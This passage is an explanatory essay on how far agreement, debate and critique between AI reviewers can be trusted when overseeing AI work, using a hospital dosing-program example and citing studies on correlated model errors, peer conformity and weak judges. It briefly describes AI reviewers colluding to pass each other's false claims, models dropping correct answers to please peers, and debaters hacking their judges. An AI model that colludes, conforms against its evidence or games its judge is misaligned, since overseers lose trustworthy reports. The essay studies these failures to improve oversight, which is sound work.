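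Refereed delegation can therefore show that the program produces a dose of 400 milligrams, but not that 400 milligrams is safe. It also works only if every honest run gives exactly the same result. Runs of the same AI model on different chips can give slightly different results because the chips round numbers in a different order, so developers would have to make the chips do the calculations in the same order.

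### Narrowing a debate between AI models

Most questions put to AI advisers don't break down into steps as neatly as a computer program does, but software can still settle some facts in a debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had a judge answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the exact matches as verified for the judge. A debater could still invent a quotation, but it would not be marked as verified.

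This check catches false quotations but not accurate ones that mislead. Reviewer A might quote "The program displays a request if no kidney test is available" from the hospital's manual. The software would verify the quotation even if the manual described the old version of the program. Reviewer B would have to point out the manual's date, and could quote the title page to prove it. With the check, the reviewers no longer have to argue about what the manual contains, only about whether it is relevant.

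Debate protocols also save time by letting unchallenged claims stand. In the debate about counting primes, the judge never checks the half that B leaves unchallenged. This is safe because B needs only one false figure to win. But if B has to answer eight claims in a reply with room for three, the other five stand even if B knows they are false. The rules can prevent this by making a debater lose if even one claim is refuted, though an honest debater who made a minor slip would then lose too.

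A better rule for ordinary briefings might require each reviewer to mark every claim by the other as accepted, disputed or unchecked. A claim that B accepted after running the program deserves more trust than one B had no time to look at, but under the usual rule B says nothing about either, so the manager can't tell them apart. The manager should also avoid reusing an unchallenged claim in a later decision, since B may have let it pass only because it didn't affect this one. Even when B marks a claim as accepted, the manager needs to know whether B checked it independently or made the same mistake as A.

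## When does agreement show that a claim is true?

When two reviewers both accept a claim, it may be almost certain to be true, or no more likely to be true than before they checked it. Suppose an AI model drafts 1,000 claims about dosing programs, and 100 of them are false. Reviewers A and B check each claim before the hospital manager sees it. Each catches 80 of the 100 false claims, and neither rejects a true one.

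If A works alone, 20 false claims get through with the 900 true ones, so 2.2% of the accepted claims are false. If B's misses are independent of A's, B catches 16 of those 20, and four remain. If B misses exactly the same claims as A, all 20 remain. If both reviewers want the claims to stand and keep quiet about any fault, all 100 false claims get through.

| Reviewers | False claims that both accept | All claims that both accept | Share that is false |
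|---|---|---|---|
| Each catches 80%, with independent misses | 4 | 904 | 0.4% |
| Each catches 80%, with identical misses | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| Each catches 30%, with independent misses | 49 | 949 | 5.2% |
| Both want the claims to stand | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

The manager sees the same two signatures in every row. Those signatures are good evidence that a claim is true only if someone would gain by objecting to a false one, the reviewers make different mistakes, and they can detect the fault. Refereed delegation assumes that at least one prover is honest, but there is no guarantee that any reviewer of an ordinary claim is.

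How reliable agreement is also depends on the quality of the draft. If half of the 1,000 claims were false, two good reviewers who miss errors independently would let 20 false claims through, and 3.8% of the agreed claims would be false.

Opposed interests protect against the worst row of the table, but they don't by themselves produce the best one. Suppose A objects only to false claims that count against the new program, and B only to those that count in its favour. Each false claim then has one motivated checker, who misses 20% of them, so 2.2% of the agreed claims are false. The rate falls to 0.4% only if each reviewer is also willing to object to false claims that help its own side. A false claim that suits both sides has no motivated checker. For example, if neither reviewer wants to run the trial again, neither has a motive to challenge a false statement that the trial records were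 complete.

Frivolous objections reduce the number of agreed claims but need not make them less reliable. If B disputes half of the claims it believes, just to make the program look doubtful, the manager gets 460 agreed claims instead of 920. Ten of the 460 are false, so the error rate is still 2.2%. However, the manager has many more disputes to settle.

### Rivals who say the same thing

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested whether people can learn from two experts with opposing financial incentives. They gave 324 students two-choice maths problems from the SAT, a US university entrance test. Students had 60 seconds per problem. They earned 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. A control group worked alone.

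In the other groups, the experimenter picked two students at random to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who didn't. The other expert's payments were the reverse. Each then reported "a" or "b" to the listeners, and either could lie. The listeners knew that one expert was on their side and the other was against them, but not which was which. The experimenter picked new experts for each problem, so nobody could build a reputation.

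Economic theory predicted that the experts would be no help. Their reports were cheap talk, meaning that nobody checked them or penalised lying. A listener who hears "a" from one expert and "b" from the other can't tell whom to believe. Hearing "a" twice shouldn't help either, since the hostile expert has no reason to give up a chance to deceive, nor the friendly one a chance to tell the truth. If the friendly expert always told the truth, the hostile one would always contradict it, and the reports would never match. Listeners should therefore ignore both experts and do the maths themselves.

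Competition raised the chance of a correct answer by about 14 percentage points over the control group, although the 95% confidence interval just included zero. The gain came from problems on which both experts told the truth, where the chance of a correct answer rose by 37 points. Listeners apparently assumed that two matching reports must be true, which was a good assumption because both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

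The hostile expert can't easily exploit this rule of thumb, because two reports can match on the wrong answer only if the friendly expert also lies and so loses money. It is more surprising that hostile experts sometimes told the truth. Many experiments find that people reveal more than their interests would suggest, and economists often attribute this to a dislike of lying. A more ruthless expert would have contradicted the friendly one every time, leaving the listeners no matching reports to trust. So agreement between strict opponents is good evidence, but the manager shouldn't expect them to agree often on the points that decide the case.

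Boudreau and McCubbins then added rules that courts also use in some form. The table shows the change in honesty relative to experts with no added rule and the change in correct answers relative to the control group. An asterisk marks results whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Added rule | Change in experts' chance of telling the truth (points) | Change in listeners' chance of a correct answer (points) |
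|---|---|---|
| None | – | +14* |
| $1 fine for each lie | +41 | +51 |
| $5 fine for each lie | +45 | +50 |
| $15 fine for each lie | +44 | +56 |
| 50% chance that the experimenter corrects lies | +5* | +23 |
| The same, with a $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Experimenter always corrects lies | +22* | +54 |
| The same, with a $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| Experts exchange reasons | −11* | +44 |

A $1 fine worked nearly as well as a $15 one, even though a hostile expert could make $5.50 by misleading a typical group of 11 listeners. The threat of a check did little to increase honesty unless it came with a fine. If the hospital manager can check only half of the reviewers' claims, it probably matters more that there is some penalty for a false claim than that the penalty is large.

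The exchange of reasons helped listeners even without agreement between the experts. Each expert could give up to three reasons, and listeners read the transcript. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so they never agreed. Listeners still did much better than the control group, and about as well (43 points) when each reason cost the expert $1. Some reasons may have let a listener check the answer directly, which is easier with a school maths problem than with a dosing program.

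The rule of thumb also seems to depend on the setting. When the experts faced a $1 or $5 fine, matching true reports gave listeners no detectable extra benefit, although the experts never both lied in those groups. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest the fines may have changed what listeners assumed about the experts.

This experiment isolates the effect of opposed interests. Both experts had seen the answer, so unlike real reviewers, they couldn't share a mistake or overlook a fault.

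### Is a second adviser better than one?

The control group in that experiment heard no experts, so the results show only that hearing two rival experts is better than hearing none. A manager who already has reviewer A would want to know whether two rivals are better than one adviser, which the results don't show.

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, made that comparison. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero. Two advisers saw it, and a decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One adviser always wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other "negative". An adviser could report any number in the range but paid a penalty proportional to the size of the lie. In one version only the first adviser reported, and in the other both did.

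The second adviser didn't improve the decisions. Each adviser spent roughly as much on lies as a single adviser had, so total spending about doubled, but each misled the decision-maker less often. The decision-makers were sometimes too sceptical and sometimes too trusting. In theory, competition had little to add, because in both versions the costs of lying could let the decision-maker work out the truth every time. But neither group came close enough to that to make the second adviser redundant, so the result still counts against the idea that rivalry alone will inform the judge.

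Albertazzi and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments with two advisers. In one experiment, two advisers revealed more than a single adviser did when the hidden fact had several dimensions. In two others, adding a second adviser did not improve decisions when the fact was a single number. The dosing decision has several dimensions, such as accuracy, missing tests and interruptions to staff, but results from an abstract laboratory game may not apply to a hospital.

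What the opponent knows also matters. In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block and colleagues compared two ways of settling a dispute in which the party who deserved to lose was hiding a damaging fact. In the adversarial procedure, the two parties controlled the evidence and a referee listened passively, while in the inquisitorial procedure the referee asked the questions. The inquisitorial procedure uncovered the hidden fact more often and led to more accurate decisions when the other party knew nothing about it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had a clue.

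For reviewer B, such a clue might be a line about missing kidney tests in an old manual. B would then know what to ask A. Without a clue, B may accept A's summary in good faith, and the manager would take B's agreement as confirmation. In that case, the money may be better spent on an investigator than on a second advocate.

Block also examined cases in which the fact never came out. Shin had argued that a judge should then decide against the party more likely to have had the evidence. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) reports that the people deciding didn't reason this way, and that they were more inclined to divide the money equally under the adversarial procedure. So if neither reviewer mentions a risk, an untrained manager may well treat the evidence as balanced, when the silence should count against the reviewer more likely to have had evidence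 about it.

### Do AI advisers make different mistakes?

Two human specialists have usually trained in different places and seen different patients, whereas two AI models may have learned from much of the same text and gone through similar training afterwards. A good deal of recent evidence suggests that the models' mistakes overlap.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies, so using reviewers from two companies doesn't guarantee independent opinions. One Google model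 and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their verdicts with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones), and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

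A standard formula converts the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges: n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain and colleagues also ran five small models, each with two styles of prompt, making ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Two reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.3. The effective number measures how much information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

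A more useful measure is how often two models are wrong when they agree. If each is wrong on 8% of questions and their errors are independent, about 0.7% of their shared verdicts are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, about 5% are wrong. A second strong model is still worth having, since the error rate falls from 8% to 5% on questions where the two agree. But a manager who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about seven.

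A strong model and a weak one share far fewer errors than two strong ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones (models that anyone can download). Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. On these figures, a leading model and a small one would disagree on roughly 35% of questions, compared with 6% or 7% for two leading models. When the leading and small models agreed, they would still be wrong about 5% of the time, so the manager would get many more disputes without more reliable agreement.

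Larger panels don't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine together gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and the best single model did about as well as the panel. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements about language, but it is hard to explain such a large gap in accuracy that way.

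Legal questions have firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the majority vote sometimes rejected a correct answer.

The errors overlap partly because some questions are hard. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of the same model on judging what teammates believe or intend. Shared difficulty alone predicted that the copies would fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as independent models. Copies of more accurate models also shared errors beyond that prediction. Claude Opus 5.5 had 1.66 times as many joint failures as difficulty could explain, while two smaller models had no excess. The cause makes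 little difference to the manager, because a fault that is hard for everyone to see gets through two reviews as easily as one that both models were trained to overlook.

Human forecasters seem to share fewer errors than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Agreement between two AI models may therefore be weaker evidence that a claim is true than agreement between two expert witnesses in court.

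However, the overlap in errors varies a lot between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used a set of very difficult science questions and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. In four example pairs, the rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. So it is worth testing a pair before relying on their agreement.

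The manager could check whether the two reviewers' errors are independent by planting 100 known false claims among the drafts and counting how many both reviewers accept. If each misses about 20, then four shared misses would suggest independence, while 20 would mean that the second reviewer is redundant. The planted errors should resemble those that matter, because reviewers who reliably catch arithmetic errors may still both overlook a change in how the program handles missing kidney tests.

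An average correlation can hide such a weakness. When Hossain and colleagues changed the trusted answers so that one group of biased judges failed together, the correlation among all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent even though its majority verdicts had become less reliable.

Reviewers can also share mistakes because they share evidence. If A and B both rely on the trial run of 2,000 patients, neither review will show how the program handles patients without a recent test, however different the two models are. To reduce this risk, one model could read the code while the other runs the program on unusual patients.

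### When one reviewer gives in

All these figures come from models that answered separately. Advisers who write an agreed account talk to each other, and one of them may drop a correct objection.

In the dosing example with independent misses, both reviewers catch 64 of the 100 false claims, both miss four, and only one catches the other 32. If the reviewer who objects alone always stands firm, only the four that both missed get through. If that reviewer gives in half the time, another 16 get through, making 20, and 2.2% of the agreed claims are false, the same error rate as with a single reviewer. If that reviewer always gives in, 36 get through and the error rate rises to 3.8%, which is worse than having one reviewer.

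AI models do give in to one another. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), groups of three small models answered questions, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers over two rounds. (AI researchers often call this multi-agent debate, though no model has a side to defend and a majority vote, rather than a judge, decides the answer.) On common-sense questions, all ten combinations of models scored 0.8 to 8 percentage points lower after the discussion than a simple vote on their first answers. On general knowledge, one group fell from 40% to 28%, but a group of three different models gained 5.6 points. Results on maths problems were mixed.

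Models often moved from a correct answer to a wrong one after reading other models' reasoning. These models were weak by current standards, and they were prompted to use the other answers as "additional advice", which probably encouraged them to change their answers. Some of the smaller losses in accuracy are within the margin of error.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, others always lie, and spies may do either. Since each puzzle had a known solution, they could follow corrections step by step. Pressure from a majority made models less likely to correct a mistake independently. The most successful teams could overturn a wrong consensus. How well the models reasoned and how much they differed mattered most, while changing the order of discussion or showing each model's confidence had little effect.

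Such discussion may not add much even when it does no harm. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues that found no significant difference in accuracy between models that debated and models that answered independently, when both groups combined their answers the same way. The harder problem was picking the correct answer when the models disagreed.

A model that adopts its peers' answer may not have been persuaded by it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that abandoned a correct answer after scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong one. The questions took two steps, such as working out which country contains the Sagrada Familia and then recalling a fact about that country. In three of the four models tested, the internal activity still represented the original result of the first step (Spain, here) alongside the one that would support the peers'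 answer. Internal activity is only a rough guide to what a model believes, but this finding suggests that some of the stated consensus was compliance rather than persuasion.

When an agreed account is written this way, both reviewers could sign a claim that one of them had good reason to doubt. The manager can then fall into the agreement trap even if both reviewers are honest.

Models might also collude, each letting the other's false claims pass because they share a goal or expect the same favour in return. Their agreement would then be no evidence that a claim is true, as in the last row of the dosing table. The same can happen without collusion if training has made the models reluctant to contradict each other.

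The easiest protection is to have each reviewer record a verdict on every claim before seeing the other's verdicts. The manager can then compare these first verdicts with the agreed account and ask what new evidence led a reviewer to withdraw each objection. This would show which of the 32 objections the reviewers dropped during the discussion, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that both made at the start or a fact missing from the draft.

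## Can a weak judge weigh opposing arguments?

When reviewers A and B disagree about the dosing program, the hospital manager has to choose between them while knowing less than either. The manager may learn what matters by hearing them argue, or may just side with the reviewer who sounds more certain. Researchers have tested this with people and AI models as judges. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies compare debate with different alternatives.

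### Compared with what?

Suppose the manager has to decide whether each of 100 changes is safe. An AI adviser that gives its own opinion is right about 75 of them. The manager can't judge a lone adviser's arguments and always accepts them. These figures and the others in this table are invented.

| What the manager gets | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No help | 55 |
| One adviser, with a coin toss deciding whether it argues for the right answer | 50 |
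| One adviser, arguing for the answer it believes | 75 |
| Separate arguments for both answers, with no replies | 68 |
| A debate | 70 |

The measured benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with, even when the debate itself stays the same. Debate shows a gain of 20 points over the coin-toss adviser, but a loss of five against an adviser that chooses its own answer. Compared with separate arguments, the replies in a debate add only two points, so most of the benefit comes from hearing both sides.

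Kenton and colleagues use the coin toss to imitate a worst case, in which human feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *Confirmation Bias* that it also produces as many wrong answers as right ones, which makes it easier to measure how judges handle each. But a real manager is more likely to have an adviser that is usually right, and may be tempted to trust it every time.

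The total number of correct decisions can also be a poor guide. A manager who always trusts the adviser makes 75 correct decisions but catches none of the adviser's 25 mistakes. Suppose that after the debates the manager follows 55 of the adviser's 75 correct recommendations and overrules 15 of the 25 wrong ones. The manager then makes only 70 correct decisions but catches most of the mistakes. If those mistakes could lead to overdoses, the debates may be worthwhile even though the manager rejected 20 good recommendations.

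### Debates about a hidden text

In most early experiments, including the one with verified quotations, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't see. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument between people didn't make judges more accurate. By contrast, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, reported that judges did better after debates between people than after consultancies in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues add that many of the judges' errors in the consultancies resulted from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same story can quote the passage that the consultant left out.

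In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues obtained good results with AI debaters, and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But they saw no such benefit in a few tests that had no hidden text and used the same model as judge and debaters.

Kenton and colleagues tested this more widely, with AI judges on nine tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat the coin-toss version of consultancy on all of them. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but a judge who could read that text did at least as well without debate. On the other tasks, debate gave a small advantage or none over a judge answering alone, even when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters.

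If the dispute about the dosing program depends entirely on one page of the test log, the manager should probably just read that page. Debate seems more useful when the log has 10,000 pages and reviewer B knows which one to quote.

In Kenton and colleagues' open version of consultancy, the consultant was equally convincing whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer, so rewarding it for convincing the judge could reinforce its mistakes. Adding an opponent who had to argue for the other answer made judges slightly worse at accepting right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones. This is the trade-off in the example of the 100 changes, where debate can be worth having even if it lowers the total score.

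These judges were models from 2024 or earlier. Kenton and colleagues suspected that developers had trained them mostly to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates. The judges in the 2023 experiment began with no strong opinion about the story, so the findings may not apply to a manager who already trusts or distrusts the new software.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could change people's minds. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. A person's general belief about a development can affect which statements they believe. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is more likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s funded only exploratory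 research. About half the participants began with the right general belief and half with the wrong one.

Each person chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, people questioned a single consultant assigned to one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

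The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, so part of its improvement may be a drift back towards the average. The 57.6% score is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

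Still, the debates seem to have improved people's sense of when they were right. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who read a debate alone with those who went on to discuss it. After reading, 61.3% of the pooled group were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, so a manager who feels sure after hearing only reviewer A has little reason to trust that feeling.

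Using several judges may also help. When groups read a debate and then voted, with more confident members' votes counting for more, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after reading didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the groups that talked. A hospital committee choosing between A and B could reasonably have its members read both sides and vote before they talk to each other.

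Salman Rahman and colleagues had studied prior beliefs in *AI debate aids assessment of controversial claims* (2025). According to Carro and colleagues, they also separated judges who held mainstream views from sceptics, and found that debate did better than consultancy. People gained less from debate than in the newer experiment, but they started with higher accuracy. AI judges told to play a human persona did better than both the people and the ordinary AI judges.

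### Weaker AI judges

A hospital might use a small AI model to judge debates between larger ones, since people can't read every debate. Carro and colleagues tested several models on the same debates. The table shows the models' accuracy when they were given no instruction about what to believe. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
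|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4%* |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could help little and could reduce their confidence in correct answers. Gemma, the smallest, fell from fairly accurate to no better than a coin toss. Consultancy was no safer and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

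Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold the right or the wrong general belief. For Claude Sonnet 4, this had opposite effects in the two groups, so the average across both hardly changed.

| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| Wrong | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

Debate pushed this judge further towards what it already believed, perhaps because a debate always includes an argument for the judge's existing view, while half the time a lone consultant argues only against it. Other models were easier to correct. When Gemini 2.5 Pro started with the wrong belief, its accuracy rose, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. Judges were told both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if given strong reasons, so some may have been following the first instruction and not really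 weighing the arguments.

Forcing AI judges to agree can make them less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Among panels that began with a majority holding the right belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. By contrast, discussion without forced consensus raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of mixed models from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different demographic personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the personas made the difference.

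### How able does the judge have to be?

Other experiments suggest that some AI judges can use a critic well. Elasky and colleagues tested their version of debate on programming problems and puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer, a second copy could criticise it or agree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. They compared this with a consultant that argued for its own answer, which is harder for debate to beat than a consultant whose answer is assigned by coin toss.

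Macro-F1, the score used to measure the judge, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves everything is correct 60% of the time but scores only 37.5 out of 100. The table compares the five pairs of models. Its last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Task | Strong model and judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Score after debate compared with consultancy | Judge's own checking, consultancy → debate |
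|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

The two small changes are within the range of chance. With a simpler prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant.

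Elasky and colleagues conclude that a judge's ability to solve a problem doesn't predict whether debate will help. Only the most able judge benefited on the programming problems, but Gemini 3 Flash gained a lot on the puzzles even though it could solve just one in eight. For debate to help, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In both failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing the critic. Five pairs are too few to show which of these mattered more.

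The judges benefited mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. A critic could point to an input that made a program fail, and the judge could try it. In the dosing case, reviewer B could name one patient with no recent kidney test, which is much easier to check than a general claim that the program is unsafe.

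Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Without the later replies, judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Adding a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the judge seems to have needed criticism and not just more text. A manager might therefore do well to ask B for one careful criticism of A's recommendation and skip the rebuttals.

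However, B in this experiment was free to agree and gained nothing by objecting. The successful judges' scores also ended up within three points of the critic's own, so these judges may have had little protection against a critic who wanted to mislead them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes judge hacking as the default outcome when debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, unless the rules restrict the debaters.

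*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, gives some reason for optimism about more capable judges. In debates over questions designed to catch common misconceptions, such judges did better, while more capable debaters did not win more often. But this experiment also assumed that both debaters would earnestly argue against each other.

Before relying on a judge, the manager could follow Elasky and colleagues' advice and test the judge on old cases with known answers. The test should show whether the critic finds more faults than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A judge that reports "the reviewer raised a concern about missing tests" without looking at the code would fail, even if its summary were accurate.

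### An adviser that is usually right

A person can appear to supervise an AI well without assessing its arguments. Suppose an adviser is right on 75 of 100 questions, including 15 of the 20 whose answers the manager already knows. If the manager answers those 20 personally and accepts the adviser's answers to the other 80, they get 80 right, 20 from the manager and 60 from the adviser. This beats the adviser alone, but the manager has caught none of the adviser's 20 mistakes on the harder questions. If the questions become so hard that the manager knows none of the answers, the advantage disappears.

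Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy in data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On general knowledge questions, people were most accurate when they didn't talk to the chatbot, and each extra message was associated with lower odds of a correct answer. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but the data still don't show that cross-examining the chatbot made the teams successful.

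Recchia and colleagues then had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. Those who could only chat with the model were right 69% of the time, while those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so reading both sides brought people close to the score they would have got by accepting all of its answers.

For their main experiment, they recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and learned that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

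Participants with the list were right on 73% of questions, those without it on 74%, and GPT-4 on 75%. After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, which shows how strongly a usually reliable answer can influence people. The experiment did not test debate, which Recchia examined with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

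The research helped somewhat, because people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. This can be reasonable after a thorough search, but twenty minutes gives a layperson little time to investigate a surgical question. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested lines of research would help a layperson find the right answer. A manager who has read reviewer A's recommendation could make the same mistake by searching for problems with the new program, finding nothing about kidney tests and becoming more confident that it is safe.

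A debate might prevent this by supplying the contradicting evidence, but the order in which the judge sees the arguments and the AI's recommendation probably matters. Recchia and colleagues suggest that a judge should ideally not know which side the AI favours. The manager could read the cases for acceptance and refusal, record a provisional decision, and only then learn which one the AI recommends. Recchia and colleagues also knew of no published test in which people supervised a leading model better with a special procedure than when the model simply argued for its own answer. Elasky and colleagues made that kind of comparison, but with AI models as judges.

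### Harder questions and less able listeners

Even a judge with no prior opinion may find an argument too difficult to follow. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) studied this in *Competition in the Courtroom*, using experiments with rival experts and maths problems. They called a problem hard if fewer than half of the people working alone had solved it, and they divided listeners at the middle of the range of their SAT maths scores. The "unsophisticated" half still included people who had done better than 87% of test-takers, so the comparison is between moderately good and very good students.

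A right answer earns 50 cents and a wrong answer loses 50 cents, so someone who answers every problem and earns an average of 10 cents per problem is right 60% of the time. The table gives estimated average earnings per problem, in cents.

| What listeners heard | Lower-scoring half | Higher-scoring half | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Rival experts' answers | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
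| The same, with a $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| The same, with every false answer corrected | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Rival experts' answers and reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |

Hearing two possibly contradictory answers without reasons did not help the lower-scoring half of the listeners. When the experts also exchanged reasons, these listeners earned nearly four times as much, and the remaining gap between the halves could be due to chance. So a less knowledgeable judge can learn from an argument, at least if they have some grounding in the subject.

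But the benefit came almost entirely from the easy problems. On hard ones, listeners who read the experts' reasons earned 12 cents, about the same as listeners who heard only their answers. Boudreau and McCubbins think the reasons were too difficult to understand or were replaced by accusations of lying. A $1 fine for lying raised earnings on the same problems to 36 cents.

This is a problem for using debate to oversee AI, because the manager needs help most with the hard questions. If A and B argue about whether a rounding rule could accumulate errors over several doses, the manager may learn little from their reasons. Agreeing beforehand on a penalty for false claims, or paying for an independent test, might be more useful. But only people who sometimes know the truth can impose such a penalty. The experimenter had the answer to every maths problem, while the hospital may never learn which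 reviewer was right about the rounding.

A partial check can also fail. When the experimenter corrected false answers only half the time, with no fine, listeners lost an average of 9 cents on hard problems. With a $1 fine for anyone caught lying, they gained an average of 43 cents, but with a $2 fine they gained only 14. These estimates are evidently too imprecise to use for choosing the size of a penalty.

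### When the judge lists the evidence and ignores it

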